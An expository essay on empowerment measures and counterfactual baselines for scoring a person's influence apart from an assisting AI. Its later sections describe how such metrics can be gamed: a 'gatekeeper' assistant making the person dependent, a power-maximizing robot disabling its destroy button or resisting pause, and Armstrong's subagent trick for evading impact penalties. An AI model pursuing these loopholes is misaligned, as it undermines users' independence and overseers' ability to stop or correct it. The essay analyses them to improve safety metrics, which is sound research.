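# Counterfactual baselines for measuring a person's empowerment apart from an assisting AI

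## What empowerment measures and where the assistant enters the score

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment* for any creature or machine that senses and acts, as a way to score a situation by the options it leaves open, without fixing a goal first. Researchers have since applied it to people who work with AI systems. Some train an assistant to raise the person's score, so that it can help without guessing what the person wants. Others want to monitor such a score. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), for example, motivate their work in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* partly by the worry that people could lose control to AI systems through many small transfers, each unremarkable.

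Both uses have the same problem. Once an AI system helps, part of the person's influence runs through that system, and the usual score doesn't separate this part from the rest. Separating them requires computing the score again under a different assumption about the assistant, for example that it is gone or that a phrasebook does its job. The assumption about the assistant used to compute the person's empowerment is called the *baseline*, and it is counterfactual when it describes a situation other than the actual one. Different baselines can give very different answers about the same person and the same assistant. To see why, we need to look at the definition of empowerment in some detail.

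### Channels and capacity

In information theory, a *channel* is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Suppose a person can send a messenger to the tax office or the housing office, and the messenger goes to the wrong one one time in ten. The inputs are the two instructions, and the outputs are the two offices. For each instruction, the channel gives a probability of 0.9 for the correct office and 0.1 for the other. The channel does not include how often the person gives each instruction.

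*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome, also in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 16 equally likely outcomes has 4, and a certain outcome has 0. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of the input reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

If the person gives both instructions equally often, an onlooker who has not heard the instruction has 1 bit of uncertainty about where the messenger will turn up. An onlooker who has heard it still has about 0.47 bits, because of the one-in-ten error. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets such a quantity as a combination of variety and controllability. A roulette wheel has plenty of variety, but the player's choice of number has no effect on where the ball lands, so the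 mutual information between the two is zero.

Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. A person who always picks the tax office transmits nothing, however good the messenger. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest value over all ways of mixing the inputs:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

For the messenger, the best mix is half and half, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. Less symmetric cases require a search for the best mix, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), sets out the steps. The algorithm starts with all inputs equally likely, computes how far each input's outputs differ from the average output, shifts probability towards the inputs whose outputs differ most, and repeats until the value settles.

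### From capacity to empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues treat acting on the world as sending a message into it. The input is a sequence of actions, the output is what the agent's own sensor reads some steps later, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel between the two. Later work often takes the future state of the world as the output and makes the starting state explicit. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, who built human empowerment into an assistant's reward, write it this way:

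$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $A$ the person's action sequence and $S_T$ the state at the horizon $T$. The distribution $p(a)$ is used to score the state, not to predict what the person will do. Someone who visits the same office every week still gets full credit for the other offices they could visit. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this *potential* empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They distinguish it from *effective* empowerment, which is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries about the future. Papers on assistance use "empowerment" for both, but all the scores below measure potential empowerment.

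In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula reduces to a count. Salge and colleagues give the argument. Once the actions are known, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so $H(S_T \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S_T)$. Entropy is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. The person can always arrange this by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing evenly among them. With $N$ distinguishable outcomes within reach, then,

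$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 N$$

Empowerment counts two action sequences that end in the same place as one. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) points out that an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has no control and scores zero.

The same paper gives the example of an agent that can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells on an unbounded grid. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells, so five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. The paper then adds a box. If the box cannot move, it blocks some paths, and the score near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now also controls the box's final position. The agent has the same actions and sensor in both cases, and only the box behaves differently. If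 the agent cannot see the pushable box, the score returns to 5.93 bits everywhere. Anyone computing empowerment therefore has to decide what counts as a different outcome before comparing scores.

### Adding the assistant

The 2005 model has three parts: the agent's sensor, its actuator and a variable $R$ for the rest of the system. An AI assistant fits into $R$ without any change to the definition. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. This is harmless for an animal on its own, but when a person has an assistant, it doesn't separate the assistant's contribution from the environment's.

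To make the contribution visible, one writes the dynamics with two actions instead of one. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the form $P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$: the next state $s'$ depends on the current state, on the human's action $a_H$ and on the robot's action $a_R$. The robot chooses its action by a policy $\pi_R(a_R \mid s)$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then obtain the person's channel by averaging over that policy:

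$$p(s' \mid s, a_H) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

For a horizon of several steps, we apply the rule step by step, and the person's score, $\mathcal{E}(s \mid \pi_R)$, is the capacity of the resulting channel. When the assistant acts as it actually does, this score is the person's *assisted empowerment*. In this version both parties act at the same moment, so the assistant answers a request one step later, once the request is part of the state.

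Because the sum includes $\pi_R$, changing the assistant's policy can change the score even when nothing about the person changes. Suppose the messenger is the assistant and can go either to the office the person names or to the other one. If the messenger always goes to the named office, the person has 1 bit. If the messenger goes to the other office one time in ten, the person has 0.53 bits, as before. If the messenger decides by coin toss, either instruction leads to either office with equal probability, and the person has 0 bits. The person can give the same two instructions in all three cases.

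To compute the person's empowerment, one averages the dynamics and then takes the capacity. Averaging the scores instead gives a different number. Each of the messenger's two actions, taken alone, would leave the person a full bit, so the average score is 1 bit, but with the coin-tossing messenger the person has 0. If the messenger announced the result of the toss in advance, the person could adjust the instruction and keep the whole bit. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, an agent that cannot tell which state the world is in has at most the average empowerment of one that can.

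A messenger who *always* goes to the wrong office also leaves the person 1 bit, because capacity measures influence and has no term for what the person wants. The score is the same whether the person knows about the habit and gives the opposite instruction, or doesn't know and gets the wrong office every time.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a sharper case, in which the same human in the same starting state faces two different robot policies over three steps. Under one policy a board of seven switches responds to the human, while every move towards the human's four possible goals fails. At each step the human can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. Under the other policy the switches are dead and the goals respond. The human can then reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none, which makes 13 histories and about 3.70 bits.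 The higher score goes with the policy under which the human cannot attain a single goal. (These figures count whole histories, and the human may react along the way. The 2005 definition counts end points of sequences chosen in advance, so bits from different papers are not always comparable.)

The averaging formula takes the assistant's policy as given, which is enough for scoring one person beside one existing assistant. This works even if the assistant learns from the person, as long as the state includes the assistant's memory. The formula doesn't cover two parties that each choose a policy in response to the other's choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formulation does not extend directly to several interacting agents, and Salge and colleagues describe situations in which one agent's empowerment can rise only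 at another's expense.

### A newcomer and sixteen offices

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. Its scores are arithmetic from the definition, not measurements.

A newcomer arrives in a foreign town with 16 offices and has one piece of business to bring to an office in the first month. The outcome is which office has dealt with it by the end of that month. The state includes the local phrases the newcomer knows. On arrival, these are enough for 4 of the offices, one of which is a general enquiries desk. A newcomer who tries any of the other 12 without help ends up back at that desk. Each choice leads to one certain outcome, so empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of offices the newcomer can reach.

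Suppose the newcomer has one of three assistants. An interpreter translates at any office but teaches nothing. A teacher stays away from the offices and gives lessons, and within the month the newcomer learns the phrases for 4 more offices. A gatekeeper routes all the newcomer's dealings through itself, including those with the 4 offices the newcomer could have handled alone, and passes on every request faithfully.

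| Assistant | Offices within reach in the first month | Assisted empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 bits |
| Interpreter | 16 | 4 bits |
| Teacher | 8 | 3 bits |
| Gatekeeper | 16 | 4 bits |

The row for no assistant is there for comparison. The figures depend on the horizon $T$, which is one month here. The teacher would add almost nothing over a single day, and over ten years the newcomer would probably pick up the language anyway, so all four rows would drift towards 4 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that with a long enough horizon an agent can get everywhere from anywhere, and the score no longer distinguishes one situation from another. The interpreter's higher score over one month therefore doesn't show that an interpreter is a better kind of help than a teacher.

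The tie between interpreter and gatekeeper, by contrast, holds at every horizon within the month once both are in place. With either of them, a request for any office leads to that office with certainty, so the two channels are identical and have the same capacity. A more refined statistic that depends only on the channel doesn't break the tie either. For example, the newcomer's chance of reaching whichever office they need is 100 per cent in both cases.

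Yet most people would judge the two arrangements very differently. The interpreter leaves the newcomer's dealings with the first 4 offices unchanged, whereas the gatekeeper takes them over. The cases differ in what the newcomer could do if the assistant were absent or acted otherwise. The assisted channel holds no information about that, so measuring it requires a second score, computed under a different assumption about the assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) similarly compares bystanders' influence under the assistant's learned policy with their influence under a reference policy. The choice of reference is much less obvious for the person the assistant serves.

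The question is which assumption about the assistant would distinguish the interpreter from the gatekeeper, and how much legitimate help it would penalise. An interpreter helps only while present, so a baseline strict enough to lower the gatekeeper's score may also lower the interpreter's. A baseline that credits only what the newcomer keeps after the help ends would favour the teacher, even for a visitor who is leaving at the end of the month and has no use for the language.

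## What published assistance methods assume about the assistant

A method that scores a person's influence needs a set of possible futures, simulated or taken from records, and has to assume something about the assistant in each one. The assistant may act as it really does, move at random, stay still or be absent. Each of these assumptions is a baseline, although the papers on assistance seldom discuss it as a choice, and one paper's pseudocode uses a different baseline from its definition. None of the papers below tries to distinguish an interpreter from a gatekeeper, but their assumptions about the assistant determine whether their scores could do so.

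### Counting end states

AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), the 2020 method of Du and colleagues, trains an assistant by reinforcement learning: a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The reward has two parts:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the person's empowerment.

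In the simplest test, a simulated person heads for a goal cell on a grid, and blocks that only the assistant can move stand in the way. To score a situation, Du and colleagues sample 1,000 trajectories, count the distinct final states of the person and the blocks, and take the logarithm. They don't state whether the assistant moves during these trajectories, but the meaning of the score depends on it. If the assistant stays still, the count is the number of cells the person can reach alone in the current layout. If the assistant moves, every new arrangement of blocks adds to the count, even though the person cannot move them.

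If two blocks trap a person in a corner and the assistant stays still, there is only one end state, so the score is 0 bits. If the assistant instead shuffles the blocks among eight arrangements (an invented figure), there are at least eight end states and the score is at least 3 bits, even though the person's actions have no effect on the arrangements. Counting end states gives the channel capacity only when each of the person's action sequences has one certain outcome, which isn't the case when the assistant moves at random. The end states include the blocks' positions, which affect the count only if the assistant moves. This might suggest that the assistant does move, but the positions may equally be included because the program stores the person and blocks together.

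When four blocks surrounded a person in the centre of the grid, the assistant freed them, and they reached the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from the person's moves, with every cell as a candidate, succeeded in half of the trials. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clue. With only two candidates, one of them the true goal, the inferring assistant also succeeded every time, and it took an average of 2.57 steps, compared with 4.8 for the first assistant. These results don't show whether the score measured the person's control or the mobility of the blocks.

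Du and colleagues then tested *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program saw the player's last 20 inputs but not the landing site, and it could replace an input it rated as poor. Computing empowerment was too slow, so the reward instead used the variance of the lander's final positions across 10 random trajectories from each state. Player and copilot steer the same craft with the same six thruster settings, and the random trajectories don't distinguish the player's actions from the copilot's. A high score therefore means that the craft is easy to control, whether the player or the copilot is steering.

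Twenty people played 50 episodes with each of two copilots. They landed 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the empowerment term. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control of the lander 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When $c_{\text{emp}}$ was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

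Landing rates are weak evidence about the player's own control, because they can rise even when the player does nothing. In an earlier simulation in the same paper, one artificial player never touched the controls. It never landed alone, but it landed in 9.7 per cent of episodes with the best empowerment copilot.

### The assistant as it currently behaves

For effective empowerment, the score that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses, there is no such ambiguity. Both parties follow their current policies throughout:

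$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s^+$ is the state of the world a random number of steps after time $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight. The assistant in these futures is the real one, at its current stage of training.

The method estimates the person's influence by learning two predictions of the future state from recorded interaction. One uses the current state and both parties' current actions, and the other leaves out the person's action. The estimate is how much knowing the person's action improves the prediction. Both predictions include the assistant's current action, so the person gets no credit for it. Neither includes the assistant's later actions, so anything the assistant does then in response to the person counts as the person's influence.

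For example, in a ring-shaped kitchen in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, the trained assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion into a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead gave their choice of pot larger consequences. This seems a good way to help, but a gatekeeper who faithfully passes on every request would get the same credit for responding to the person.

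With only two blocks on the grid, the method eventually did about as well as AvE. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a cramped *Overcooked* kitchen, the method scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 5.1 for AvE. All the people in these tests were simulated, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a minimum on the average reward the person obtains, provided that the person's possible aims cover the state space evenly, every state is reachable in the long run, and the horizon is long enough. But the theorem covers only the reward the person obtains while acting alongside the assistant, so it gives no minimum once the assistant leaves.

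### Everyone else moves at random

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also defines its score under the parties' actual policies, over three steps, but the estimation procedure in its appendix works differently. To score the user or the bystander, it tries each of that agent's possible first actions and draws the other parties' actions at random. All agents then move at random for the two remaining steps, and the procedure records where the scored agent ends up. As worded, "all agents" includes the assistant.

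On that reading, the bystander's score in a given state is the same whichever assistant is present. A trained assistant can affect the result only through the states it brings about, for example by where it leaves the boxes, and not through what it would do next. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal for the rest of the episode. The procedure scores the bystander as if the assistant were about to wander off. Nor would the score reflect an assistant's readiness to open a door on request.

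The experiments cover 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, with 100 for each level of assistant capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
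| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the widest gap. The paper hypothesises that this is because the user's empowerment score is based on simulated futures in which the bystander moves at random. An assistant that maximises this score has already allowed for the bystander's movements, so it has little to gain from freezing anyone. An assistant that pursues an inferred goal may treat the same movements as interference. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because the two assistants differ in their whole objective. A cleaner test would keep the objective and change only how the bystander moves in the simulated futures. If the hypothesis is right, a modelling shortcut in the user's score had a large effect on the bystander.

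### No assistant in the data

Simulating futures becomes impractical when the state is a page of text. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, get round this with existing text. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to suggest code as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and then carries on writing. The relevant score is the information that the programmer's next piece of text, $\ell^H_{n+1}$, carries about the later text $\ell^+$, given the program so far:

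$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The inequality holds because a choice cannot carry more information than its own uncertainty. If the next words are easy to predict, writing them by hand gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well supply them. Empower uses a language model to estimate predictability and trains the assistant on the longest stretch of the existing text whose probability stays above a threshold. The paper's formula implies a threshold of about 80 per cent in the simulated tests and a much looser one, about 6 per cent, in the user study.

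This calculation doesn't include the assistant's policy, so it comes closer than the other methods to scoring a person who works alone. But Ellis and colleagues use the estimate to choose training examples, not to compare a programmer's empowerment with and without the assistant. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the training text, which consists of solutions to 4,138 programming problems, so the text doesn't show people working alone either. And because the inequality holds in only one direction, text that is hard to predict may not matter much. For example, an unusual variable name is hard to guess but changes almost nothing.

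Training with Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. A further metric multiplies success by a penalty for the programmer's effort, $0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$, where a token is a short piece of text. A correct program of 200 tokens would score about 0.90 if the programmer wrote all of it and 0.98 if the programmer only read and accepted it. The metric makes sense for measuring saved effort, but if it were used to measure what the programmer can do, it would favour an assistant that takes over the whole job, provided the code is correct.

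In the user study, eighteen people each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes without help, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Seventy-eight per cent said they would prefer to use the Empower assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were roughly half as long. Sixty-one per cent found its suggestions more relevant, but with so few people that result could easily be chance.

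The unaided period came first, so it shows what the participants could do at the start, not after getting used to an assistant. The lunar lander study likewise gave its players practice games at the start. These are the only two studies with real people among the papers discussed here. Neither scored the participants after taking the assistant away, so an assistant that works like an interpreter and one that works like a teacher might have produced the same results.

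### Counting attainable goals

All the scores so far measure influence in bits, whatever the influence is over. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. They start instead from a list of goals a person might have, each defined as a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. The *goal-attainment capability* $C_h^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that person $h$, starting in state $s$, would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it. It equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise

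$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi_h(g),\, \pi_{-h},\, \pi_r}\left[C_h^g(s')\right]$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount for delay. The expectation is over the next state $s'$ when the person pursues $g$, other people behave as the model predicts ($\pi_{-h}$) and the robot follows its policy $\pi_r$. The person's overall power combines all the goals in the list $\mathcal{G}_h$:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

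Leaving the discount aside, someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ controls how much reliability matters. At $\zeta = 1$, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain and a person who has a 50% chance at each of four both have 1 bit. At $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$. Heitzig and Potham derive $\zeta > 1$ from an axiom that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power.

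This measure depends on how the person would really behave, so it can handle a case that channel capacity gets wrong, the messenger who always goes to the wrong office. A newcomer who knows about the habit gives the opposite instruction and is certain to reach either goal, while one who doesn't know reaches neither. For the same reason, more options can reduce a person's power, since someone who chooses imperfectly is less likely to pick the option they want from a long list.

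However, the measure makes the same assumption about the assistant as effective empowerment does, because its expectation uses the robot's actual policy. (A 2025 paper by the same two researchers instead assumes the worst action the assistant is permitted to take.) With the actual policy, the interpreter and the gatekeeper still tie at 4 bits, so a better measure of power does not make up for the choice of baseline.

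In one example, Heitzig and Potham compare a person's power with the robot's help, $y$, to their smaller power without it, $x$. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A robot that maximises long-term human power will, for most parameter values, disable the destroy button. It will leave the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press one of the buttons or the difference $y - x$ is too large. The more the person's power depends on the robot, the stronger the robot's reason to prevent a pause. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a planner could reduce this dependency by allowing for a small chance that the robot later fails or turns harmful.

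### Whose control, and control over what

Choosing a baseline is not enough, as the board of seven switches from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows. Over three steps, the policy that serves the useless switches scored 9 bits, while the policy that makes all four goals attainable scored 3.70 bits.

The gap widens with the horizon $T$, because $m$ switches give $T \log_2(m+1)$ bits, which grows linearly in $T$, while $N$ goals give $\log_2(NT+1)$, which grows only logarithmically. Over ten steps, the same board would give 30 bits and the four goals about 5.4. Goal-attainment capability ranks the two policies in the opposite order. With the goals available, all four capabilities are 1 and the human has 2 bits, whereas with the switches all four are 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity.

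Both scores in this comparison use the robot's actual policy, so a different baseline would not resolve the disagreement. Suppose that without the robot the switches work and the goals are out of reach. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't define the robot's absence, so this extension is only an illustration.) A robot that makes all four goals attainable changes the human's score from 9 bits to 3.70, and subtracting the score without the robot gives −5.30 bits of help. In the opposite case, a robot that replaces four goals the human could have reached alone with a switchboard scores +5.30. The subtraction correctly isolates the robot's contribution both times, but a baseline only determines whose control the score counts, so it can't show whether that control is worth having.

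The choice between channel capacity and goal-attainment power often changes which of two situations looks better for the person, even when there is nothing useless to control. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step choice where every outcome is a possible goal and the person chooses perfectly, their measure of goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 1$ is at least as large as channel capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated this setting with eight actions, five outcomes and 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. They compared each state's capacity with a quantity that ranks the states in the same order as goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

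A simple fix is to count only outcomes that matter. If the outcome is which of the four goals, if any, the human has attained by the end, the useful policy gives five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits, and the switchboard gives one, or 0 bits. This correctly ranks the useful policy above the switchboard under any baseline that leaves their channels unchanged. However, it requires a list of things the person might want, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

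## Scoring the person with the assistant removed

The interpreter and the gatekeeper both score 4 bits while they are at work. The most direct way to distinguish them is to calculate what the newcomer could do from here on if the assistant were gone. The result, in bits, is the person's *unaided empowerment*.

### Keeping the state and changing the channel

To compute it, start from the current state and leave everything in it as it is, including what the person has learned and what the assistant has changed. Then take the assistant's influence out of the channel from this moment on, and compute the capacity again over the same horizon. If the model has an action $\varnothing$ with which the assistant does nothing, the average over the assistant's policy shrinks to a single term:

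$$p_{\varnothing}(s' \mid s, a_H) = P(s' \mid s, a_H, \varnothing)$$

Suppose the first month in the town is over and the newcomer has another month to deal with a second piece of business. The lessons have ended, and a newcomer without a teacher has picked up no new phrases. Meanwhile, the gatekeeper has persuaded all 16 offices to sign an agreement to take the newcomer's requests only through it. Once the gatekeeper is gone, no office will deal with the newcomer, so every attempt has the same outcome.

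| Assistant | Assisted empowerment | Unaided empowerment | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Interpreter | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Teacher | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Gatekeeper | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The last column is the *reliance gap*, the assisted score minus the unaided score from the same state. The interpreter has a gap of 2 bits but took nothing from the newcomer, so a gap alone doesn't show that an assistant has done harm. The unaided scores do, however, break the tie between the interpreter and the gatekeeper.

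The assistant has to stay absent for the whole horizon. If the newcomer can call the interpreter back the next morning, or hire another one, the score returns to 4 bits.

A person's score also depends on how the assistant's absence is defined. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) compares a world in which an AI is running with one in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. A footnote distinguishes what the AI being off would be evidence of from what it would cause. The two can give very different scores. Newcomers who manage without an interpreter often already speak the language, so their records would overstate what this newcomer could do alone. The assistant therefore has to be removed by intervening in the model, not just by selecting cases without one.

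### What "removed" can mean

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an AI's effects on the world, notes that all such methods need a default world for comparison, and that the most intuitive defaults have shortcomings. A world without the assistant also has shortcomings as a default.

The simplest version leaves the assistant in place and has it do nothing. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham model a broken robot this way, as one that "passes" at every step. But an idle assistant is still an object, and like the box on the grid of Klyubin and colleagues, it can lower or raise the score. In Heitzig and Potham's button example, the person's power is $x$ bits once someone has destroyed the robot. If the robot is only paused, the person's power is $x + 1$ bits when the pause button works and $x + 2$ when the destroy button works too. The extra bits come from the person's control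 over the robot.

"Doing nothing" can also be ambiguous. The copilot in *Lunar Lander* sits between the player's hands and the thrusters. If an idle copilot lets every input through, the unaided score is that of the player flying alone. If it fires no thrusters, the craft falls the same way whatever the player presses, and the score is 0 bits. An idle gatekeeper likewise holds every request, so the newcomer would have 0 bits even without the agreement, and would have 2 bits again once the gatekeeper was removed.

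To avoid this, one can delete the assistant's body, which for software means its account and running processes. One then has to specify in the model what happens to anything the assistant was holding, such as a shelf that a robot props up. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026, working draft) divides the interfaces through which an agent acts into settings that belong to the agent, such as a query or a prompt, and conditions that belong to the environment, such as an authorisation or a rate limit. Deleting the assistant deletes its settings but leaves the conditions. The agreement with the 16 offices is a condition, so it stays in force and the newcomer still has 0 bits.

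A more thorough version also deletes the devices, contracts and other agents that the assistant set up. The agreement then disappears, the 4 offices accept the newcomer's requests again, and the gatekeeper's score rises from 0 to 2 bits, the same as the interpreter's. So deleting more can hide the harm an assistant has done. Still, there is good reason to delete more than the assistant itself, because an assistant can leave a successor.

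### The subagent problem

An *impact measure* is a penalty meant to keep an AI system from changing the world too much. One kind, attainable utility, penalises changes in the system's own ability to achieve a range of goals, because a sudden change suggests that it has gained or lost power. Stuart Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) shows how a system could get round such a penalty by building a second system, a *subagent*.

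In his example, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, squares that permanently enable the robot to teleport. To keep it from gaining this power, the designer penalises any change in how soon the robot could reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. At each step, the penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and, if the penalty is heavy enough, zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest one.

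Suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby materials. While building, it stays two moves from a teleporter, so there is no penalty. Afterwards it never acts again, and because the penalty compares its behaviour with doing nothing, every further penalty is zero. The second robot walks to a teleporter and uses it to reach the blue button. The first robot will choose this plan as long as it would take three turns longer to walk to the button than to build the second robot.

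Armstrong adds that the plan also works if the comparison is with a robot that has done nothing from the start, though less cleanly when the world changes by itself. It can also work when the penalty covers losses of power. The second robot commits to teleporting the first robot to the red button within two turns of any request, then takes the first robot apart. The first robot never makes the request, but it could, so its measured power stays the same. A reader commented below the essay that, in general, the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its real power.

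The example is about an AI's own power, but the same loophole exists when measuring a person's, because the baseline removes one particular system and leaves everything else running. Suppose the gatekeeper sets up a second AI that passes on the newcomer's requests in the same way, and then goes idle. The newcomer can still reach all 16 offices, so the unaided score is 4 bits and the reliance gap is 0. The newcomer scores better than with the teacher, although they cannot deal with any office themselves. An assistant trained to maximise unaided empowerment would therefore have a reason to build a successor instead of giving lessons.

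### Where to cut

A phrasebook that covers all 16 offices also gives the newcomer 4 bits. Most people would say the phrasebook is now the newcomer's own resource, whereas the second AI is more of the same assistance. Both produce the same channel and therefore the same capacity, so the distinction has to come from the rule for what to delete. The table shows the unaided score in the invented town under three such rules.

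| What the assistant leaves behind | Delete only the assistant | Also delete AI systems it set up | Delete everything it set up outside the newcomer's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (interpreter) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Phrases for 4 more offices (teacher) | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A phrasebook for all 16 offices | 4 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| A second AI that translates | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
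| An exclusive agreement (gatekeeper) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Deleting everything gives the phrasebook no value and makes the gatekeeper look harmless. The exception for memory is also hard to justify, since the teacher put those phrases in the person's memory. Without the exception, this baseline would be close to a different one, in which the assistant had never come.

The middle rule fits ordinary judgement best, but it requires a definition of an AI system. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong warns that an imperfect definition of a subagent encourages an AI to build one that falls just outside it. A phrasebook on a phone could look up the phrase, say it aloud, or listen to the clerk and choose the reply. It isn't obvious at which point the phrasebook becomes a second assistant, and an assistant rewarded for a higher score would build something just short of that point.

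One could instead sort things by who controls them, keeping whatever the person can use and repair without anyone's permission and deleting whatever someone else can withdraw. This rule would keep a paper phrasebook and delete an online translation service, with no need to decide which of them is an agent. Taken literally, it would also delete the electricity supply and the post, so it can apply only to things the assistant introduced. It would keep a translation program that runs on the newcomer's own phone, even if the newcomer had no idea how it worked. If the main worry is that help could suddenly stop, one could instead delete whatever would fail together with the assistant, for instance because the same company runs both.

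All these rules can hide harm if they delete something harmful. Suppose a second AI enforces the gatekeeper's agreement by turning the newcomer away at every office. Deleting that AI gives the newcomer 4 offices back, and the score rises from 0 to 2 bits. A cautious scorer could compute the score twice, with the assistant's other AI systems in place and with them deleted, and keep the lower figure. A harmful successor would then still lower the score, but a helpful one would not raise it. No published comparison of such rules seems to exist, so the case for each still rests on examples like these.

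### Lost skill

Even with the assistant removed, channel capacity often doesn't reflect what the person has forgotten while the assistant did the work, because it is a maximum over all the ways of choosing among action sequences, including ones the person would never think of. For example, someone may have forgotten the four-digit code to their front door because an assistant always opens it. One of the 10,000 possible codes still opens the door, so in the model the person can bring about either outcome, open or shut, and has 1 bit, as before.

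Letting the person react to events along the way doesn't help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define capacity this way, and their definition gives a value at least as high as the original does, because it takes the maximum over every possible strategy for reacting.

The town example avoids the problem only because the state includes the phrases the newcomer knows. If the modeller had instead defined the newcomer's actions as the sounds a person can make, the newcomer would have 4 bits of empowerment on arrival, because anyone can physically produce the right sounds for all 16 offices, and neither lessons nor a phrasebook could increase that number.

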